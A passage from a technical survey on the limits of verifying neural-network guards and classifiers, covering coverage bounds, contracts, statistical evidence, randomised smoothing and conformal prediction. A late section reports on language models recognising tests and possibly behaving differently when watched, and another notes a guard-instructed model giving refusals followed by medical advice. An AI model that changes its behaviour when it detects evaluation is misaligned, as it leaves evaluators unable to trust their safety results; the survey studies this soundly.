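These verdicts add little to an ordinary test. The guards had already missed some of the 10,000 texts used to draw the boxes. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama-3.1-8B, against lower thresholds of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80. A single box around all the texts contains the missed ones, so it was bound to be violated. The same is true of the cluster boxes only if a missed text ended up in a cluster, because the clustering method can leave out isolated points.

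### What the verdict means for text

"Violated" means that some list of numbers in the box scores at or below the threshold. There may be no text that produces those numbers, and Kezins and colleagues could not turn them back into text. "Proved" would have meant that the guard flags every text whose numbers fall in the box, but it would not have shown whether the next harmful text's numbers fall there.

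To measure how often that happens, the researchers drew boxes around 9,900 texts and checked whether the 100 harmful texts they had held back fell inside. The single box for GPT-2 contained 83% of them, and the one for Llama-3.1-8B only 23%. The number of dimensions explains much of the difference. On any one axis, a new text drawn the same way has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of falling outside the range of the 9,900 earlier ones. If the axes were independent, the new text would fall inside the box about 86% of the time for the standard GPT-2, which has 768 axes, but only about 44% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096.

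The GPT-2 box also contained many of the harmless test texts. A successful proof for that box would therefore have guaranteed false alarms.

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions fitted to the harmful points. For a single bell curve, z has a normal distribution with some mean μ and standard deviation s, so the share of the curve that the guard flags is

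1 − Φ((t − μ)/s), where t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

Here τ is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the balanced threshold, this share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT.

The calculation is exact for the fitted curve, but harmful texts may not follow that curve. At the same threshold, the BERT guard caught 86 of the 100 harmful test texts, well above 55%. At the lower threshold, its share rose to 100% after rounding, although at least one of the 10,000 harmful texts still scored too low. The guard also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless test texts at that threshold.

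### The embedding gap

The rotated boxes come from the tool ANTONIO, which also produced the safeNLP benchmark. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) used the tool to study classifiers like the one in that benchmark, some for robot questions and some for medical questions. The verified two-layer network has about 4,200 parameters. Its input is the sentence's embedding, a list of 30 numbers produced by a transformer with 22 million parameters that nobody verified.

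As with single words, most points in the space don't correspond to any sentence, which is called the embedding gap. A verifier can therefore prove a property for all of the infinitely many points in a box and still cover almost no sentences apart from the one at its centre.

The next table shows the results for 3,400 robot questions and a classifier with ordinary training. Casadio and colleagues used programs to misspell and reword the questions, producing 144,500 new sentences. The last column counts the new sentences inside any box, whether or not the verifier proved that box.

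| Region | Boxes proved | New sentences inside |
|---|---|---|
| Cube around each question, 0.005 in each direction | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Cube around each question, 0.05 in each direction | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Box around each question and its word-level rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| One box around the whole class, cut back to exclude other sentences | 0.00% | 50.91% |

For medical questions, the verifier proved 97.86% of the smallest cubes, but those cubes together contained only 10 of 11,209 new sentences. Reporting only the first figure would make the classifier look almost fully verified.

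Casadio and colleagues improved on this by training the network on the worst points in each box, switching to a complete verifier and discarding rewordings whose embeddings pointed in a very different direction from the original's. The proved boxes then contained 21.65% of the reworded robot questions and 70.6% of the reworded medical ones. These figures are close to the shares of boxes proved, 21.89% and 73.47%, as one would expect if most of the sentences counted were also used to draw the boxes. Coverage of new questions from real users may therefore be lower.

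The boxes can also contain the wrong sentences. When the researchers asked the language model Vicuna to reword "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" That is no longer a question about being a robot. Two people checked a sample of Vicuna's rewordings of robot-dataset sentences. One judged that 78% still had the right label, and the other judged that 70% did. If a bad rewording helps define a box, a proof for that box guarantees that the classifier gets that rewording wrong.

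Among the proved boxes, containing a known sentence from the other class was a much rarer problem than missing coverage. At most 3 of the 3,400 robot boxes were proved and also contained such a sentence, and none of the 989 medical boxes did. Casadio and colleagues consider these errors tolerable in a filter, because refusing a harmless question is inconvenient, while missing a medical one may be dangerous.

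### A bound for the whole system

Coverage links a proof about the guard to the failure rate of the system. Suppose a product must never let a medical question reach its language model, and let R be the region in which the proof holds. Among medical questions,

P(failure) = P(failure and input in R) + P(failure and input outside R).

If failure is impossible inside R, the first term is zero. The second can't be larger than the probability of being outside R, so

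P(failure) ≤ P(input outside R).

Among questions drawn in the same way as the medical rewordings, 29.4% were outside the proved boxes (R), so up to 29.4% could get through. In an ordinary test, the same kind of classifier missed only about 5% of reworded medical questions. The bound is higher because it counts every question outside R as a failure. If testers could show that the guard misses at most 10% of the questions outside R, the bound would fall to 2.94%. Testers have to estimate both the share of questions outside R and the failure rate there statistically.

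The rule no longer applies if the proved property is weaker than the safety property. "The guard flags every input in R" concerns harmful prompts, while a user may care whether the response is harmful. A harmless prompt can also lead to a harmful response, and most harmless prompts are outside R. If 95% of all prompts are harmless, P(input outside R) is close to 95% and the bound is almost useless. If R contains prompts that lead to harmful responses, the first term is no longer zero and has to be added back.

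The system can also fail after the guard flags a question, because another program must act on the flag. Casadio and colleagues suggest sending flagged questions to a rule-based system with tightly controlled answers. If the product instead instructs the language model to refuse, the system can fail even inside R. When the researchers gave Vicuna such an instruction, some of its answers gave the required refusal and then medical advice.

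Steps before the guard matter too. Kezins and colleagues trained the BERT and GPT-2 guards on texts of at most 512 tokens. If a product cuts longer prompts to that length for the guard but passes the full text to the language model, a request at token 600 reaches the model unchecked.

Attackers cause a different problem, because P(input outside R) depends on who chooses the inputs. Suppose ordinary users leave R once in 1,000 requests, which gives a bound of 0.1%. An attacker who always chooses texts outside R faces no proved barrier at all, so the bound for that person is 100%. If 1% of requests come from such attackers, the overall bound is

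0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1%.

Most of the remaining risk then comes from people who are trying to cause harm. They may not need to know where R is, since 77 of the 100 new harmful texts were outside the Llama-3.1-8B box without anyone trying to avoid it. Inside R, the proof holds against attackers too.

### Joining proofs with contracts

Engineers combine proofs about components through assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component has a contract, made up of an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its behavior when that assumption holds. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the simplest rule, which is that two components together satisfy a property P if one satisfies P whenever an assumption A holds and the other ensures A.

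Suppose one proof shows that a car's camera software measures distances to within one metre in daylight, and another shows that the braking software stops the car in time if the distance is correct to within two metres. Together, the proofs show that the car stops in time in daylight. If the first proof only showed accuracy to within three metres, both proofs could still be correct, but they would not show that the car stops in time.

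A guard in front of a language model needs a similar chain. The last layer's contract is that it flags every embedding in R, and the program behind it must send every flagged text to a fixed reply. The transformer at the front would have to map every harmful text to an embedding in R. Neither Kezins and colleagues nor Casadio and colleagues prove that it does. Such a proof would need a mathematical definition of "harmful text" and would have to cover a transformer much larger than verifiers can handle.

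Contracts also show when a developer can replace a component. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines a contract as a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours. A component meets it if all of its behaviours in A are also in G. To compare two contracts, each G is first extended to include everything outside its own A. A new contract (A₂, G₂) can then replace the old one (A₁, G₁) if

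A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁.

A replacement component must work under at least the same conditions as the old one and guarantee at least as much. A camera that is accurate to within half a metre in daylight and at dusk meets this test. A retrained transformer in a guard may not, even if its last layer stays the same, because retraining changes the embeddings and the old region R may now contain different texts.

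The same method can divide a single network into parts. Duong, Shriver and colleagues present the tool CoVeNN in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025). Networks are growing faster than the memory of the GPUs that verifiers run on, so CoVeNN uses an existing verifier to solve a sequence of smaller problems. On 140 specifications for seven networks, it verified nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers.

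The main difficulty is finding a suitable assumption about the values passed from one part to the next. In the earlier two-ReLU network, we can prove that the first part keeps h₁ and h₂ each between 0 and 1, but this is too weak to show that h₁ + h₂ stays below 1.5. Proving h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 would be enough. CoVeNN refines its assumptions step by step until the smaller problems are accurate enough to be useful. Its parts all belong to one network with known weights, so the method doesn't provide the missing contract between a text's meaning and its embedding.

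Many components can only meet their contracts most of the time. *ScenicProver* (2025) therefore gives each contract a probability of being satisfied over many simulated or real runs of a system. Suppose the camera contract fails in at most 1% of runs and the braking contract in at most 2%. If a run takes place in daylight and both contracts are satisfied, the car stops in time, so

P(car fails to stop in time) ≤ P(not daylight) + 0.01 + 0.02.

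This is the earlier bound with two extra terms, and all the probabilities must refer to the same mix of runs. A contract in ScenicProver also counts as satisfied when its assumption is false. The camera contract's assumption is false at night, so the contract is satisfied then even if the camera detects nothing. A high probability of satisfaction may therefore only mean that the assumption rarely holds.

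*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, calls for researchers to verify the interfaces between components too, such as the step that turns a network's output into symbols that another program uses. In a product with a guard, the interfaces would include the threshold, the cut-off for long prompts and the rule that redirects flagged texts.

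### Proofs that include a model of the world

The most ambitious version of this approach extends the contract to everything the AI system affects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation in that model stays below a stated limit.

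The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) covers closed-loop verification of neural network controllers, which already has this structure on a small scale. The equations of motion are the world model, and the set of states the machine must avoid is the specification.

A safety proof for a controller can fail to hold in practice if the world model is wrong. Suppose the model of a car assumes that the brakes can always slow it by at least 6 metres per second every second. From 20 metres per second, the car then stops within 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 metres, so a controller that brakes 40 metres before an obstacle is provably safe. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second. The car would then need 100 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle, even though the proof contains no mistake.

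Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this problem is decisive for the dangers people worry about most. Proofs are about symbols, and their conclusions apply to the physical world only as far as the model of that world is accurate. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a far more detailed model of its effects on the human body than any that exists, as well as measurements of the starting conditions that are often impossible to obtain. Dickson doubts that better AI will remove these obstacles soon enough, because more computing power doesn't replace missing measurements. He adds that a certificate for a physical device would need continued inspections, since someone could alter the device after the proof.

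One reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of accurate. If the car's model allows for ice, the proof also holds on dry roads, but the controller has to brake 100 metres before every obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow the model to include uncertainty, so one proof can cover many possible worlds. This works well when the system can still do something useful under worst-case assumptions. For an AI that designs DNA sequences, a model cautious enough to cover everything biologists don't know might rule out almost every new sequence.

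Another response is to check the model's assumptions while the system is running. A car could measure how well its tyres grip and slow down when the road becomes slippery. This protects the car only if it detects the ice before it needs to brake. Similarly, a product could accept only texts in a region that it treats as harmless and give a fixed reply to everything else. The guard's handling of texts outside the region would then no longer matter, but users would get the fixed reply to many ordinary questions. Harmful texts whose embeddings fall inside the region would still be accepted.

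The results from 2025 and 2026 support the proposal for narrow tasks but do not answer Dickson's main objection. CoVeNN makes larger networks easier to verify, and ScenicProver offers a way to combine components that sometimes fail, but neither makes a world model more accurate. Engineers can describe a car's motion in a few equations and measure their error, but they have no comparable equations for how people will act on a language model's output.

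## What statistical evidence must accompany a proof?

A proof that a guard flags every text in a region R bounds a product's failure rate only when combined with two measurements: how often real inputs fall outside R, and how often the product fails on those inputs. Testers have to estimate both from samples. If a program labels the sampled outputs, testers also need that program's error rates. Robustness proofs raise a similar problem, because each covers a single example, while users care about a whole population.

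### Proofs over a sample of examples

Suppose a developer draws 500 images at random from those a classifier will receive and runs a verifier on each. The verifier proves local robustness for 310 images, finds counterexamples for 120 and returns "unknown" for 70. Each proof is certain, but the proportion of images proved robust, 62%, depends on which 500 the developer drew.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, measures this uncertainty. If the true share is p, the number of successes in n independent draws follows the binomial distribution. After x successes, the interval runs from p_L to p_U, which solve

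P(x or more successes | p_L) = 0.025,

P(x or fewer successes | p_U) = 0.025.

If the true share were below p_L, a result as high as x would be too unlikely, and if it were above p_U, a result as low as x would be too unlikely. When x is 310 out of 500, the interval runs from about 58% to 66%. The 95% confidence means that if many developers each drew their own sample and calculated an interval this way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true share.

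The interval so far counts undecided images as failures. Some of the 70 undecided images may be robust, so the share of robust images in the sample is between 62% and 76%. With sampling error, the share in the population is between about 58% and 80%. A faster verifier or more computing time can shrink the part of this range that comes from undecided images, but only more images can shrink the rest. A reader who sees only "62% verified" can't tell which would help, so a report should give all three counts.

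A confidence interval cannot correct for filtering in the sample. α,β-CROWN's 62.5% proof rate on the vision transformers at VNN-COMP comes from a filtered sample of images, so an interval around it would apply only to other images that pass the same filter.

### Coverage and the remainder

Coverage must be estimated from a sample of actual use. Suppose testers fix the region R, then draw 2,000 inputs from a product's traffic and find that 40 of them, or 2%, fall outside it. Only an underestimate would be dangerous, so the testers can use a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is about 2.6%. If the product can't fail inside R, this is also an upper bound on its failure rate, even if it fails on every input outside R.

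Small samples leave wide intervals. The boxes that Kezins and colleagues drew contained 83 of 100 new harmful texts for GPT-2 and 23 for Llama-3.1-8B, which gives 95% intervals of about 74% to 90% and 15% to 32%. These intervals apply to texts from the same machine-written dataset, and nobody has measured what share of real users' harmful texts the boxes contain.

Testing the inputs outside R lowers the bound on failures. Suppose the testers collect 300 such inputs and the product handles them all correctly. To keep 95% confidence in the combined result, they can allow each estimate a 2.5% chance of error. The upper bounds are then 2.7% for falling outside R and 1.2% for failing there, and multiplying them gives an upper bound of about 0.033% on the failure rate.

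Without the proof, testers would need about 9,000 inputs from ordinary traffic, with no failures, to support the same claim. With the proof, they must collect more inputs, about 15,000, to find 300 outside R at a rate of 2%. But a program can check whether an input lies in R, while deciding whether an output is acceptable may need a person. With the proof, people only have to judge the outputs for the 300 inputs it doesn't cover.

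### What a test without failures supports

The figure for those 300 inputs comes from the simplest case of the Clopper-Pearson method. If a product fails with probability p, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this permits in a million uses |
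|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A test of 3,000 inputs with no failures is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 0.1%, or a thousand failures in a million uses. A popular product may handle a million requests in a day. The true rate may also be far lower, because a product that never fails would pass the same test. If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the upper bound rises to about 0.16%, and the testers would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 0.1%.

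### Errors in the labels

These formulas assume that the evaluator detects every failure. Many evaluations rely on a judge, usually another language model, to flag bad outputs. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and never flags a good output. The true failure rate is then the flagged rate divided by 0.9, so 3,000 outputs without a flag support a bound of 0.1%/0.9, or about 0.11%. Over a million uses, this bound allows about 1,110 failures instead of 1,000.

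That correction is small, but the testers also have to measure the judge's 10% miss rate. If they show the judge 50 known failures and it catches 45, its true miss rate could be as high as 20%, which raises the bound to 0.125%. Each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of error, so confidence in the result falls to 90%.

False alarms do more damage when failures are rare. Write R for the true failure rate, t for the share of failures that the judge flags and f for the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. The judge flags

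t·R + f·(1 − R)

of all outputs. With t = 90% and f = 1%, a product that fails 0.1% of the time gets flags on 1.09% of its outputs, and more than nine out of ten of those flags are false alarms. A perfect product gets flags on 1%.

As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, the raw share of flags is therefore a biased estimate unless the judge is perfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which solves the equation for the true rate:

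R = (flagged share − f)/(t − f).

Correcting the estimate isn't enough to certify a product, because t and f are themselves estimated from a limited number of human labels. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that accounts for this uncertainty. People label a small set of outputs to estimate how often the judge errs, and the judge labels a much larger set. The product passes if the number of outputs the judge flags is below a threshold, which is lower when the estimates of t and f are less certain.

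For example, suppose the product must fail less than 25% of the time, people label 25 bad and 75 acceptable outputs, and the judge labels 10,000. If the judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable outputs, it would flag 30% of the outputs of a product at the limit. The formula lowers the threshold for flagged outputs from 30% to about 25%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 19%. Almost all of this safety margin is due to the uncertainty from having only 100 human labels, so another 10,000 judge labels would hardly change it.

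Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and answers from a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The method kept the rate of wrongful passes near the intended 5%, but it beat a test that used just the human labels only when the judge was good enough. They describe the guarantee as valid for finite samples, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. They also warn that their approximation may lose precision when failures are rare.

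Their formula implies a larger problem when failures are rare. For the judge with f = 1% and a target of 0.1%, the test has to distinguish 1.09% from 1%, which requires a very precise estimate of f. People would have to label about 34,000 acceptable outputs before a perfect product had even a 50% chance of passing. Labelling 3,000 of the product's outputs directly and finding no failures would support the same claim without a judge.

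It takes less work to have people read every output that the judge flags, which at f = 1% is about 30 of 3,000. The calculation then has to account only for the judge's misses, not its false alarms.

### Sampled and proved bounds for one prompt

In a rare direct comparison of sampling and proof, Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson method to find an upper limit on the probability of a harmful response to a single prompt, and search the generation tree to prove a lower limit. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens in total. The table shows their results at temperature 1, with the model choosing from its ten most likely tokens at each step. Sampling found no harmful response in any of these cases, so on its own it gave a lower limit of zero.

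| Model | Request | Proved lower limit | Sampled upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Explosive, presented as lawful work | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Explosive | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Breaking into a wireless network | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Bank robbery | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10.2% |

The upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens contain few responses. Nazeri and colleagues use two-sided intervals, for which the upper limit after zero failures in n responses is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). A limit of 26.4% corresponds to 12 responses, and a limit of 5.2% corresponds to 69.

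In the second row, the two limits differ by a factor of more than 100,000. If a million users sent that prompt, the proof would guarantee an average of at least 0.4 harmful responses, while the sample would be consistent with an average as high as 52,000. More sampling would lower the upper limit, but lowering it to one in a million would take about 3.7 million responses, none of them harmful. The search for the lower limit also returns harmful responses that developers can study.

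Both limits depend on the settings. At temperature 0.2, the proved limit for Phi-4 is zero, and the one for Llama on the explosive request is about a trillion times lower than at temperature 1. The true probability may not fall by the same factor, because the search may have found a smaller part of it at the lower temperature.

The results also depend on what counts as harmful. In the first three rows, a response counts as harmful if it contains one of three listed names, so a refusal that mentions a name would also count. Responses could have at most 128 tokens. The researchers plan to extend the method from single prompts to distributions of prompts. They also expect their search may work less well on larger models.

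### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also support a claim about every input in a region. Randomised smoothing does this by replacing the original classifier with one that adds random noise to an image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. A change to the image that is small compared with the noise can't alter the share of noisy copies assigned to each class by much.

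*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the formula. Let σ be the standard deviation of normally distributed noise, p₁ a lower bound on the probability of the winning class and p₂ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. The class stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A change of length d can lower the winner's probability at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ) and raise the runner-up's at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + d/σ). These two values meet when d equals r.

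The bounds p₁ and p₂ come from sampling. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network assigns all 1,000 noisy copies to the same class. With 99.9% confidence, p₁ is at least 0.001^(1/1,000), or 99.3%. Taking p₂ as the remaining 0.7% gives a radius of 1.23. With 10,000 copies that all agree, the radius is only 30% larger, at 1.60.

The randomness comes from the noise that the tester draws, while the change to the image may arise naturally or be chosen by an attacker. If the estimate of p₁ is correct, the result holds for every change within the radius. There is a small chance, fixed in advance, that the estimate is wrong and the certificate is false. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), existing methods typically keep this chance below 0.1%, which requires thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image. *LipNeXt* describes even that risk as unacceptable where security is critical and develops a deterministic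 method based on Lipschitz constants, the approach that Murray adapted to floating-point arithmetic.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. A company that verifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the original network, which is much faster, has no guarantee. Using the smoothed classifier adds another small chance of error, because it decides each answer by a vote over new noisy copies of the input.

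The method treats the network as a black box and needs no bounds for each layer, so it could be applied to photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes. But the network has to classify noisy images correctly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that three earlier methods certified 10 to 13% of the smaller CIFAR-10 images at the smallest radius when the network was trained without noise, which is close to guessing among ten classes. When the network was trained with noise, they certified 56 to 70%.

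The same paper reports certification nearly ten times faster on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by replacing part of the sampling with a calculation on a simplified, locally linear version of the network. Another way to handle noise is to remove it with an image generator before classification, which lets developers use an existing classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that such generators misjudge the amount of noise. It reports that training the classifier to tolerate the resulting errors gives the best certified accuracy so far on both datasets and on handwritten digits.

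### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, a classifier returns a set of labels instead of just one. The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label as often as the developer specifies.

Suppose the target is 90% and the developer has 99 new examples with known labels. The developer scores each example by how badly the network's output fits the correct label, using a measure such as 1 minus the probability the network assigned to that label. The 90th smallest score is the threshold. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%.

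If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. This guarantee requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the distribution. Feng and colleagues note that such methods require only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the examples is equally probable.

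The 90% guarantee is an average over possible calibration examples and new inputs. If nine in ten inputs are easy and the set always contains their correct label, the method can fail on every difficult input and still meet the target. The set may also be too large to be useful. For a medical filter, a set that contains both "medical" and "not medical" is correct but doesn't tell the filter which label to choose. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for difficult ones. A smoothing certificate does cover such an attacker, within its radius.

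### When the sample doesn't represent use

Trials are often not independent, so their number can overstate the evidence. Suppose testers write 30 prompts and use a program to produce 100 rewordings of each. If all rewordings of a prompt succeed or fail together, the 3,000 trials contain only 30 independent results. If no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is then 9.5%, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would give.

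The distribution of inputs can also change after the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in use. They note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from site to site, and that nobody knew how to use a failure rate measured in one environment to calculate the rate in another. The same problem arises when a guard is tested on questions from adults in one country and a company then offers it to schools in another.

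Choosing which result to report after seeing them all can yield a test with no failures by luck. A product that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If a developer tests 20 versions that all fail at this rate and publishes the best result, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%. The same problem arises when testers keep sampling until the interval looks good, or draw the region R around the inputs they will use to measure coverage. Feng and colleagues ask for separate data to choose the judge, or a stricter test if the same data must be used for both the choice and the test.

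Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing a fault can introduce a new one, with no limit on how much worse the repair makes the program. Trials from before the repair are therefore weak evidence about the repaired version. Retraining a neural network changes many weights at once, so the count of failure-free trials should restart from zero afterward, preferably with inputs not used in training.

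Coverage and failure rates measured on ordinary inputs don't carry over to attackers' inputs, so testers need a separate estimate of the failure rate for attacks from outside R. Red-teaming can show that attacks succeed, but a red team's attempts are not a random sample of future attacks, so finding no successful attack doesn't show that future ones will rarely succeed.

### Models that can recognise a test

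A language model may respond differently because its input looks like a test, a problem that older software rarely had. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test prompts, never fails on those, and recognises no tests in real use. Of 3,000 trials without a failure, only the 600 with unrecognised prompts are evidence about real use, and they support an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. If the model recognises every test prompt, the trials support no bound.

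In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

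Such measurements depend on the model and the questions used. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in scores for real transcripts depended on which model had written them, and that questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another. Needham and colleagues (2025) reported values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model uses tools, on an earlier benchmark with different transcripts and questions.

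Models that can recognise a test when asked don't necessarily use that ability. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. They assume that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Evidence on whether test awareness changes behaviour is mixed. Several research groups changed models' safety-related behaviour by adjusting the internal activations linked to test awareness. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues from the same year, in which reasoning models that stated they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

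*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside organisation that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. Developers can reduce the risk of a model recognising a test by sampling from real traffic, which contains no signs of one, provided that users have agreed and the model is already in use.

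This problem doesn't affect a proof over a region R, because the network is a fixed function and the proof covers every input in R, whether or not it looks like a test. Nor does it affect the coverage estimate if that comes from real traffic, because the estimate counts inputs and doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Only the estimated failure rate outside R can still be affected. A proof for a single prompt, such as one from BEAVER, offers less protection, since that prompt may itself look like a test.

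### Failures too rare to test for

Even with representative samples and honest behaviour, testing takes too long to confirm the lowest failure rates. Engineers met this limit in aviation, where a critical system may need a failure rate below one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this figure is reasonable because, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

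If a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that a test would take 1.1 million years to produce a single failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also examined a shortcut, extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its faults. In one experiment, the program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

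Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from a different kind of statistics. They start with an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To establish an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, we must either watch the program run for a billion hours without a failure or start with strong reasons to trust it.

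The limit these results set varies between systems. Butler and Finelli note that a system which receives one input a month could reach their target in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. A language model can likewise answer three million test prompts on many machines at once, so sampling can test for a failure rate of one in a million. Labelling the three million answers without error is harder. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) saw the same shift in ordinary software when they reviewed the argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheaper computers had made long tests possible, and the doubt was now whether the program that checks the answers could be trusted.

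A proof can supply some of the strong prior reasons that testing needs. In the coverage example, at most 2.7% of inputs were outside R. To claim an overall failure rate of one in a million, testers would need about 100,000 trials outside R without a failure, instead of three million without the proof. For a network such as ACAS Xu, which has five inputs in known ranges, a proof may cover the whole input space, leaving no inputs to test by sampling.

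The proof then becomes the largest source of doubt. Littlewood and Strigini point out that it may contain an error, and that it concerns a formal description, which may not match the product itself. An engineer who sees a 1% chance of either problem can't have more than 99% confidence in a claim that rests on the proof, however low the claimed failure rate is. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody recorded how often proved properties turned out to be false.

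SoundnessBench has begun to supply such counts for neural networks, but its 2025 set had only 50 false specifications. By the zero-failure rule, a verifier that reported none of them as proved could still be wrong on up to 6% of similar specifications.

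## What should a label on a partly verified model say?

A verifier's error count is useful only if all its verdicts mean the same thing. For most tools at VNN-COMP 2025, "unsat" meant a proof, but from NNV it could mean a probabilistic guarantee, and from SobolBox it could mean that a search had found no violations.

### One word for three kinds of evidence

NNV's developers describe their probabilistic method in VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*. The method trains a small ReLU network g to imitate the original network f on the input region. Because g is small, NNV can compute a set that contains every output g can produce. It then measures how far f and g differ on sampled inputs, uses conformal prediction to turn those differences into a margin, and widens the set by that margin.

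Suppose g's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the specification requires an output below 1.2. NNV compares f and g on 99 random inputs, and the 95th smallest difference is 0.05. For another input drawn the same way, f returns a number between −0.05 and 1.05 with a probability of at least 95%. That range is below 1.2, so NNV can answer "unsat", but f might return 3 for an unsampled input.

Developers accept this weaker guarantee because the strict calculation doesn't scale. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) gives the example of segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image. Computing the set of all their possible outputs quickly becomes infeasible.

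Judging by its scores, NNV probably used the probabilistic method on the CIFAR-100 and object-detection benchmarks, though Kaulen and colleagues don't state which of its verdicts came from that method. NNV proved only 71 of the 139 true specifications for the small ACAS Xu networks. On CIFAR-100, where the networks have about 200 times as many parameters, it received credit for 190 proofs, while α,β-CROWN received credit for 100. On the object-detection benchmark, NNV received credit for 71 and α,β-CROWN for 61.

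SobolBox's errors are easier to trace. Its count of incorrect results rose from 55 to 437 when the organisers allowed the tolerance of one millionth. The whole increase came from the sentence classifiers of safeNLP, where errors rose from 21 to 403. In both counts, SAT ReLU accounts for 33 errors and ACAS Xu for one.

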